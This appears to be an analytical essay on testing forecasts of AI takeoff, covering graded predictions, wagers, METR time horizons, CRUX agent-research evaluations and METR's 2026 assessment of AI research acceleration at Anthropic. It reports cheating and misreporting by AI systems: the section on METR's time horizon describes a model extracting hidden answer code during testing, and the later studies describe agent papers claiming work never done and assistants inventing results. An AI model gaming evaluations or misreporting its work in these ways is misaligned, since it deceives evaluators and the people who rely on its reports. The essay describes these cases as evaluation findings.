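People who expected rapid progress have also made many mistakes. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several predictions that AI would achieve more by the end of 2025 than it did. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by then, which he defined as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. Aidan McLaughlin, who posts as Aidan McLau, gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. Neither happened. A forecast with a single deadline is scored the same whether the event happens a year late or never, so people who care about the difference should make forecasts for several deadlines.

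In a 2025 survey that Lifland helped to organise, forecasters expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, to reach 88 per cent by the end of the year, but it reached only 81. They also predicted only about half of the revenue that the leading AI companies earned, so whether they seem too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI depends on the measure used. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make the more aggressive benchmark forecasts.

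*AI 2027* is the most ambitious forecast whose authors have graded it themselves. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. It gives each prediction a pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. It puts the overall pace at about 0.65.

The individual results varied a great deal:

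| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| When the leading company was worth $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The authors thought most of their qualitative predictions had held up. For example, AI agents had become useful to programmers but were struggling to find a wide public. The overall grade depends on the method of averaging. Counting each of the 15 numerical predictions equally gives 75 per cent, but seven of them were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, so the authors averaged by category instead. An error in a graph also made one result ambiguous, because METR's time horizons were growing slightly faster than the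 correct curve but only two thirds as fast as the published one.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, with a single best estimate of about 75 per cent. They had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so this doesn't necessarily mean that progress had caught up. They also reported clear misses, including the prediction that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026. Their largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in public opinion, although they suspected that they had chosen a poor survey to measure it.

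The lowest grade in February, 17 per cent, was for how much AI speeds up AI research, the quantity that matters most to the takeoff argument. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, drew attention to this grade. The authors replied that it was so low mainly because they had overestimated the starting point. When they wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published an experiment in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. By the end of 2025, AI was helping researchers about as much as the authors had thought it was at the start. Their explanation is reasonable, but it also means a reader in April 2025 would have believed the process was further along than it was.

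Being at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace is also limited evidence about its authors' judgement. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's dates were similar to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. By the time they published it, the scenario was faster than the authors' medians. A single scenario can't receive a logarithmic score because it doesn't give probabilities to other outcomes. We also can't use the grade to judge whether the authors did better than their critics, because the normal-technology essay did not include a comparable list of numbers for 2025 and 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor would need to forecast the same quantities for a fair comparison.

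The rest of the scenario is also harder to judge by the accuracy of its opening. Steady progress until 2027 is consistent with the view that AI research will later run into a bottleneck, so the scenario's early accuracy is only weak evidence against that view. The AI Futures Project itself wrote in February that by the end of 2026 there would probably not be enough evidence to be highly confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

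### Where bets go wrong

Good wagers are scarce because people with very different long-run views often expect the same things in the short run. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and the start-up Mechanize, whose timelines differ largely because they disagree about how well benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI. A bet on a benchmark score would not test that disagreement. Longer lists of tasks may help a little, since each added task is another chance to find a disagreement. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on a set of tasks for AI to attempt by the end of 2027, and Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025.

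People can argue about the wording of even a simple question. The olympiad wager borrowed its conditions from an existing challenge, which required the winning AI to be open source, and Yudkowsky had to clarify that he was forecasting only technical ability. Traders in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* market later argued about whether a model that did well on the previous year's problems would count. Others wondered whether the AI had to write its proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. According to Manifold, Christiano said he would concede either way. After the results, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that reported scores can depend heavily on test conditions, such as extra time, hints, or the freedom to submit only the best of many attempts.

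None of these arguments changed the outcome, because the market's rules allowed it to settle as soon as either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. This works well between opponents who trust each other to concede. Others can name a neutral judge and let the judge follow the spirit of the question. Even with a judge, people can disagree about what a result means. In the discussion of *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, one reader thought the medal should obviously not surprise anyone who had been paying attention. Another replied that its timing, and which company announced it, were still informative. A third doubted OpenAI's claim that its methods would carry over to tasks whose results are hard to check, because mathematical proofs are not a good example of such tasks.

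Money may also fail to motivate people to bet on AI. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has no reason to accept a bet that pays out afterwards, and someone who expects AI to make everyone rich may not care about the winnings. Long waits also discourage people who expect neither outcome. In 2022, one trader on the olympiad market thought the probability of a yes was far too high and pushed it down from 58 to 40 per cent, but complained that the money would be locked up for years.

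One solution is for the sceptic to pay first. Suppose Mary thinks the world is safe and John thinks AI will probably destroy it within five years. Mary gives John $1,000 today, and he promises to pay her $2,000 in five years if they are both still alive. If John is right, he can use the money before the catastrophe and never repays it. If Mary is right, she doubles her money. Ignoring interest, John should accept if he thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 50 per cent, and Mary should offer the bet if she thinks it is below that.

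The deal is a loan to John at about 15 per cent a year. If a bank would lend to him at 8 per cent, he should go to the bank first, since a catastrophe would cancel that debt too. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post about *AI 2027* made a similar point while offering to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. He argued that people should take out cheap bank loans until these are no longer worth it, and then accept his bet as well. Mary also has to trust John to repay her after he has spent five years expecting the world to end. If she asks for less interest than the bank would, John might accept just to get a cheap loan, and the bet would no longer be evidence of what he believes.

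People can avoid this problem by staking their reputations, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did, and by choosing questions that will be settled well before any catastrophe. But people who forecast such questions well may be no better at forecasting an event without precedent. The tournament gives some reason for this doubt, since short-run accuracy was not correlated with any particular view of long-term risk. Still, people who forecast a takeoff usually rely on claims about how fast AI is improving now. If they are repeatedly wrong about that, they should become less confident in their takeoff forecasts, though a good record can't prove them right.

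The tournament's next answers are due in 2030 and should be more informative. On one question, participants forecast whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 1 per cent. If he does, the experts would outscore the superforecasters by 3.2 bits, more than three times Yudkowsky's margin over Christiano; if he doesn't, the superforecasters would lead by only 0.12 bits.

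## Testing what AI agents can do

Anyone with access to an AI model can test what it does today, while bets on the future of AI may take years to resolve. Experts and superforecasters in the 2025 pilot survey roughly agreed on what would follow if AI could do month-long research projects, which suggests testing whether it can. Developers publish test results with every new model, but few of these results have brought the two sides closer.

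Both sides would have to agree beforehand on what a result would mean. They would also have to accept that the task resembles the work they disagree about, or sceptics could dismiss a pass as irrelevant. The score shouldn't depend on a procedural detail that the losing side could blame. These requirements are hard to meet together because automatic marking gives an exact score but works only for well-defined tasks, while messy, realistic tasks need human judges, who may be biased.

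### Why high benchmark scores settle little

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually marked automatically. It is saturated once AI does at least as well as expert humans on it. In a joint essay in Asterisk, three *AI 2027* authors and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that by 2027 or 2028 AI could saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, but that at the end of 2029 it might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website. The essay grew out of the 2025 workshop, where some participants spent two days looking for near-term predictions they strongly disagreed about and were surprised to find none.

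Both sides expected saturation, so it gives neither a reason to change its mind. They disagree about construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A driver can know every answer in the theory test and still be unable to park. Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI could likewise be superhuman at the bug fixes in SWE-bench and still be unable to replace a software engineer. *AI 2027* treats scores as a better guide to ability than Narayanan and Kapoor do, and gives particular weight to RE-Bench and to HCAST, a collection of software tasks from METR.

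Benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI agents can do, as Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues explain in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. If a task is precise enough for a computer to mark, developers can also train their models on similar tasks. Software maintainers would reject many of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's automatic tests. But a capable agent may also fail a task because a website requires proof that its user is human. Evaluators can't afford to spend thousands of dollars on each of several hundred tasks, so they may never see what an agent could do with a larger budget.

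An exact score can still be ambiguous, because it may depend on how the model was tested. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI in a game-like environment it has never seen and gives it no instructions, so it has to work out both the rules and the goal. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI's model scored both 62.7 and 99.9 per cent when it came out in September 2026. The scores differed because the tests used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its task. The standard harness deletes the model's reasoning after every move, so that models from different companies face the same conditions. The other harness let Astra keep its reasoning between moves.

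The lower score is better for comparing models, and the higher one is better for judging what Astra can do, since people also remember what they have just tried. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra took 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than human solvers on average. The president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, called Astra the best model the foundation had tested. But the foundation warned that the score does not prove AGI, because the puzzles are closed worlds with fixed rules. If two people had bet on whether an AI would reach 90 per cent that month but had not specified the harness, both could have claimed victory.

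### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is easier to relate to real work than a percentage is. METR records or estimates how long each task takes a skilled human, then has the AI attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at 80 per cent of three-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 48-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI can work for 12 hours without help, and the AI may finish a 12-hour task in minutes.

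In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR updated the series in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report by The Information, the best models had reached about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If that continued, the horizon would reach a working month around mid-2027 and a working year around mid-2028. People who expect a fast takeoff see a trend that has lasted for years and a horizon that is now close to the length of real research projects.

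By 2026, though, the horizon had become hard to measure. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs some tasks that the model can't do. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so its horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. Cheating also made the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in the full title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

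The update included longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, which fit Naam's complaint that standard tests exaggerate how well AI handles real work.

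AI agents can improve rapidly at checkable tasks and still have weak judgement, so the November results don't contradict either side. Predicting what happens next requires knowing how fast judgement is improving, which METR could measure by giving the same judgement tasks to several generations of models.

METR has also compared AI with people by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it. METR based its test on a public contest in which people try to train a small language model as fast as possible. They seem to spend about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Six AI models had up to $10,000 each to improve on a record that was already highly optimised. The best gained about 1.5 per cent, and the expenditure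 horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR considers the estimate of human costs very uncertain, but the measure is useful because it counts the computing power that experiments use, which matters to anyone who thinks chips are the bottleneck.

### Whether AI tools speed up programmers

A model that does well alone may not make people more productive. In a trial published in July 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, cites the trial as evidence that an agent's ability in the laboratory may not carry over to work with people.

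In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 per cent less, although neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they declined to take part or did not submit the tasks for which AI would have helped them most.

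Sceptics can fairly conclude from the first trial that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. But the slowdown it found was with tools from early 2025 and is no longer good evidence about current ones. The follow-up also shows that such trials get harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

### An agent that published an iPhone app

Kapoor, Narayanan and 15 other researchers started CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) in 2026. Its members come from academia, government, civil society and industry, and have a range of expectations about AI. They run open-world evaluations, which are long, realistic tests of AI agents. People judge the agents' performance by closely inspecting a few runs. Evaluators may intervene when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability they want to measure, provided they record the intervention.

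In its first experiment, CRUX asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. The team cared less about the programming than about the bureaucracy of publishing, which required the agent to obtain the right certificates, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and pass a review by Apple's staff.

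An AI agent built and submitted an app for breathing exercises in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The experiment cost about $1,000, most of which the agent spent checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Building and submitting the app cost only $25. The agent needed avoidable help once, when it couldn't find login details that people had already given it. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, and the app's sound switch didn't work. Before the experiment, the team had spent about eight hours setting up the agent's computer and accounts.

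Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before publishing the result, because spammers might soon use agents to submit thousands of apps. The result is evidence against the view that agents can write code but not deal with institutions. However, one success doesn't show how often an agent would succeed, and Narayanan and Kapoor's main doubt about agents is their reliability.

### Two research questions and six days

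CRUX's summer 2026 study of AI research is more relevant to takeoff. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced the "shadow evaluation", in which an agent works on the main question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the result. So the agent can't find the answer online, and the judges have spent months on the question.

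The team took research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first was whether developers could measure and control a language model's personality by changing its internal weights. The second was how to build an alarm that goes off when changes in the data make a model's predictions from tables less accurate. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had $3,000 in model credits, further credits for computing power and access to the open web. The agent initially had five days, and the team added a sixth after it submitted a draft that its own AI reviewer rated a weak reject. The team also fixed a bug in the harness and asked for a clearer rewrite.

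The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented computers that kept crashing. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, and each found some minor results interesting. But they gave both papers clear rejections, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. One of them called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other objected that the agent had concluded that no signal inside the model could work after a few had failed.

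After reading the logs, the team identified five kinds of failure:

| Failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what a publishable paper needs | Both agents drew conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial data sets |
| Uncreative responses to criticism | They answered fundamental objections with caveats instead of redesigning the research |
| Failure to backtrack | They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never started again with a new approach |
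| Poor sense of time and money | One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five |
| Drifting from instructions | Both papers exceeded the page limit, and one agent never used a review tool the team had paid for |

According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the runs used only $1,130 and $1,235 of their model credits, so a larger budget probably would not have helped.

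Kirgis and his co-authors repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. In a clear improvement, this agent found a data set with real changes in it, but its experiments were still too small to answer the question, and it made no new contribution. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

Before the experiments, the team asked 12 collaborators what they expected. Their median probability that a paper would earn at least a weak accept was 30 per cent. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. These forecasts show that the mixture of strong engineering and weak research was not obvious beforehand.

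AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in 15 rounds of revision. This could matter to both sides, because if AI can recognise good research, developers could use its judgments to train agents to do better research, and the agents' failures might disappear quickly. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

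### How much two rejections can show

Two papers are a very small sample. An agent that could write an acceptable paper one time in five would still fail twice in a row 64 per cent of the time. Such an agent could be very useful to a company that could pick out the good papers, since each attempt costs about $1,200 in model credits. The argument for a more general weakness depends on the logs, where the same failures kept appearing, including in the run with a different model.

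The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are well-known sceptics, belong to the core team that chose the papers and interpreted the logs, so their scepticism could have affected the result. The team disclosed this and released most of the evidence, but not the logs and paper from the project that was still unpublished. It has also said it would like adversarial collaborators in future rounds.

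A reader of AI as Normal Technology argued that the study had tested the OpenClaw harness as much as the model, since budgeting time and deciding when to start again might depend on the harness. The authors agreed that evaluators should test the model and harness together, and noted that the result with Codex was similar. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research.

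The CRUX team planned further rounds with newer models, and other groups have since run related tests. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them from American national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and for the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, with no time limit. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, although the agents had been given them. Of these papers, 114 failed an honesty check, often because they claimed work that the agent had never done. GPT-6 Astra passed this check 11 times out of 15, far more often than any other model.

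That study has a larger sample and newer models than CRUX's, but a weaker judge. GPT-6 Astra graded the papers and may have favoured its own, and failing a single item meant failing the whole check. The two studies' findings on honesty also differ. CRUX found that some of its agents' assistants invented results, but the main agents caught the errors before the final drafts.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a December 2026 study that compared AI and human papers blind. People chose only the broad themes, and 936 agents each published a study over 12 weeks. The agents' work scored higher than recent human preprints on rigour and clarity, but lower on novelty and significance. A genuinely new method, concept or problem appeared in 89 per cent of the human papers and 20 per cent of the agents'. Language models did at least some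 of the rating, so the exact figures may be unreliable, but the result makes it less likely that CRUX's reviewers were simply prejudiced against AI.

The weakness may not last. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, the share of these tasks that agents finished without help doubled between March and October 2026.

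### The evidence from mathematics

AI's mathematical results in 2026 seem to contradict the claim that it can't do original research. These results include the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the work on the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, and says that the model has helped to solve long-standing open problems. The score is open to the usual doubts about construct validity. The solved problems are much stronger evidence, because nobody could have trained a model on answers that didn't exist.

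These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI only recombines what people have already written. They are more compatible with CRUX's findings than they may seem, because the human experts there thought the agents' initial ideas were good. The agents failed later, when they had to decide whether an experiment was convincing or a direction was worth pursuing. With a famous math problem, mathematicians already know what would count as success, and an AI can try thousands of approaches because it needs only one correct proof. Much AI research also involves choosing the question.

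The mathematical results also come from a different kind of sample, because people hear about the problems AI solved but seldom about how many it attempted. CRUX, by contrast, chose its two questions in advance and reported both failures.

Even so, the results should worry a sceptic who relies on the difference between mathematics and AI research, because some AI research can be checked too, such as work on making a model run faster or with less computing power. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect rapid progress on these tasks, but they don't think it will lead to explosive progress overall. Whether they are right depends partly on how much AI research can be checked, which CRUX's study did not measure.

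### What result would move each side

A reader of the joint essay in Asterisk asked what evidence over the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. Narayanan and Kapoor have given one clear answer, which is that the normal-technology view will have failed if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. That evidence would come too late to help anyone prepare. They have been less definite about shadow evaluations. They say that if agents began to pass, other bottlenecks could still slow progress, including some that nobody has recognised yet. *AI 2027* identifies the benchmarks it treats as informative, but not the time horizon that AI would need to replace human programmers.

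People who expect a fast takeoff could also explain away further failures. Kirgis and his co-authors concede that automating AI development may not require open-ended research, if companies can get most of the way there by improving performance on measurable targets. Neither side seems to have published how much a particular result in a study like CRUX's would change its forecast.

Before the next round, the two sides could agree on a test and on how likely agents would be to pass it with and without a fast takeoff. Suppose researchers gave agents the research questions from 40 unpublished papers, then mixed the papers the agents wrote with human papers so that judges didn't know which were which. The agents would pass if the judges accepted at least a quarter of their papers by the end of 2027. Suppose both sides put the chance of a pass at 70 per cent if a fast takeoff is coming and 20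 per cent if it isn't. Someone who now gives fast takeoff a 60 per cent chance would move to 84 per cent after a pass and 36 per cent after a failure. Someone who gives it 5 per cent would move to 16 per cent after a pass and 2 per cent after a failure.

A pass would widen the gap between them from 55 points to 68, while a failure would narrow it to 34. Both should expect the gap to shrink, because the first person gives a pass a 50 per cent chance and the second gives it about 22 per cent. The expected gap is about 51 points by the first person's forecast and 42 by the second's. The numbers are invented, and the two sides might not agree on them. If they didn't, they would at least learn whether they disagree about what agents will be able to do or about how much that matters for takeoff.

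## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

Agents that write poor papers can still speed up an AI company by fixing code, running experiments and trying out ideas for its staff. Finding out whether they do requires measuring the company as well as the agents. METR did this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, and its report gave both sides of the takeoff dispute something new and important to respond to at the same time.

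### What would have happened without AI

Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index, and now gain 20. AI might have caused the change, but the company may also have bought chips faster, hired more people or made a lucky discovery. To measure AI's contribution, an evaluator has to estimate how many points the models would have gained if nobody at the company had used AI, which no one can observe.

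If the company's computing power tripled every year throughout, that growth helps to explain why its models improve, but not why they began to improve faster. Computing power could explain the acceleration only if its own growth had sped up, and the same goes for hiring. A breakthrough or an unusually large training run raises scores once, and afterwards progress should return to roughly its old pace.

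The evaluator attributes to AI whatever gain other causes don't explain, so misjudging any other cause also means misjudging AI's contribution. If the models would have gained 12 points without AI, AI is responsible for 8 of the 10 extra points. If they would have gained 16, perhaps because the company was catching up with its rivals, AI is responsible for only 4.

### What companies report about themselves

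Another measure is how much of the research AI does. According to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code contributed to Anthropic's codebase. This is weak evidence that research has sped up, because engineers may now spend their time checking that code, and writing code may never have been what limited the pace of research.

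The amount of code is a little more informative. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to use this figure to estimate how much more research each person was getting done. Under one common assumption in economics, output is the product of coding and other work, each raised to the power of its share of the job. If coding were half the job and the other half had not changed, eight times the code would multiply output by √8, or about 2.8. Every model Kwa tried gave a factor above 2. But he assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and AI may write longer programs for the same purpose. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

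Surveying staff is simpler but less reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

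The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures came from informal polls on Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered them very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a gain for individuals is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

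A true twelvefold gain would weaken the case for an intelligence explosion. If everyone got 12 times as much done but the company progressed only twice as fast, most of the extra work must have been wasted or held up waiting for chips. A true two- or threefold gain would make the case stronger, because the extra work would then be turning into progress quite efficiently.

Anthropic also estimates how much of its research Claude does from start to finish. Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, based on an episode of an 80,000 Hours podcast, says this share rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter by August, with people still supervising. The share is useful to track over time, but it has the same weakness as the code figures. A company could hand over a quarter of its research and gain little speed if that part had never taken much time.

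### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) combined these kinds of evidence with data that outsiders had never seen. A small team worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic gave the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, a list of which staff were responsible for which advances, and figures on headcount, training compute, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. It withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or the unreleased models.

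NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic had a reason to make its research look fast because it was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, but doing so also had a drawback, since its safety policy requires more of the company once research accelerates enough.

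The main calculation that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The data included three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic's own estimate, made before METR added the newest models, was about 1.7.

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty within one version of the analysis. METR also tried changing the benchmarks and the statistical method, leaving out certain models, and adding models from other companies.

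| Estimate | How many times faster progress became |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, after October 2025 compared with before | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

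Rodriguez says almost every version of the analysis gave a figure near 2, so the lowest values in the table are exceptions. METR's overall judgement also rests on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public report. Even with that evidence, the team's members did not fully agree.

METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no sign that a shortage of chips, data or new algorithms would stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information came in. Unfortunately, the public version leaves out the analysis behind the finding, which the dispute between the explosion and Amdahl models depends on.

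### Where the 80 per cent comes from

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In the example above, without AI, the models would have gained 12 points instead of 20.

METR argues that AI caused the acceleration partly by ruling out other explanations. It is confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. It thinks a round of hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. The interviews also supported AI as the cause. One researcher told METR that colleagues had found promising directions only because they could give Claude ten ideas and "just see what sticks". Most of the benefit came from AI helping people rather than working alone, although METR saw signs that work done entirely by AI would soon matter more.

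Rodriguez also finds the timing persuasive, since progress sped up in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share grew later. If so, the date the acceleration began is weak evidence of why it continued.

Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation. It makes sense to treat the figure as the opinion of people who have seen the evidence.

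### Whether Anthropic had said something different

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Three months later, METR reported a factor of about 2, and some readers thought the company had played the problem down.

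The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also thought the overall acceleration could plausibly have passed 2. From that version's figures, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR remarked that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

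So the public statement was accurate but unhelpful. It also concerned an earlier date, and on METR's account AI's contribution was still growing.

There is another reason why the two statements can both be true. METR's factor of 2 includes every cause of the acceleration, while Anthropic's statement was about AI. If the pace doubled and AI was responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, the company would have progressed 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. AI then multiplied the pace by:

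2 / 1.2 = 1.67

With the same 80 per cent, the total acceleration would have to be about 2.7 for AI alone to have doubled the pace. That figure is near the top of METR's range.

The difference matters because Anthropic has promised to take precautions once AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. These precautions include making its models harder to steal and monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Cotra thought the company had already crossed this threshold. That seems right if the threshold refers to the total pace of progress, but METR's central figures fall short of it if only AI's contribution counts. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic told investors in its latest filing that it has crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

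### Readings that make the acceleration smaller

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same test scores differently. According to Rodriguez's summary, Ord points out that Anthropic's model Mythos was trained in a much larger run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in scores. Suppose the models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 in the year after. If 5 of the 19 points came from the jump, the lasting pace is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one.

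Before METR's study, Todd raised similar doubts about Mythos in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic had been behind on the index and might have just caught up. Mythos also cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times as large, and Anthropic could not keep increasing the size of its models at that rate. At the time, he did not believe AI was already speeding up Anthropic's researchers enough to explain the jump.

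Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left in. METR had also seen the company's figures on training compute. This is a good reply, but Ord can't check it. He and METR could still find out who is right about the scores, because they should expect different gains over the following year. If the jump was a one-off, Anthropic's models should gain about 14 points on the numbers above, but if the acceleration is lasting, they should gain at least 19. They could bet on this only if Anthropic published the scores of its internal models and the size of its training runs.

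The comparison with other companies also gives a factor of 1.4. METR offers two explanations. One is that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow or its scores understated it, in which case part of the acceleration is just catching up. The other is that Anthropic trains its models less narrowly for benchmarks than its rivals do, so the index doesn't compare them well. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, whose simulations of an intelligence explosion had come out close to even, expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but checking it with public data convinced him.

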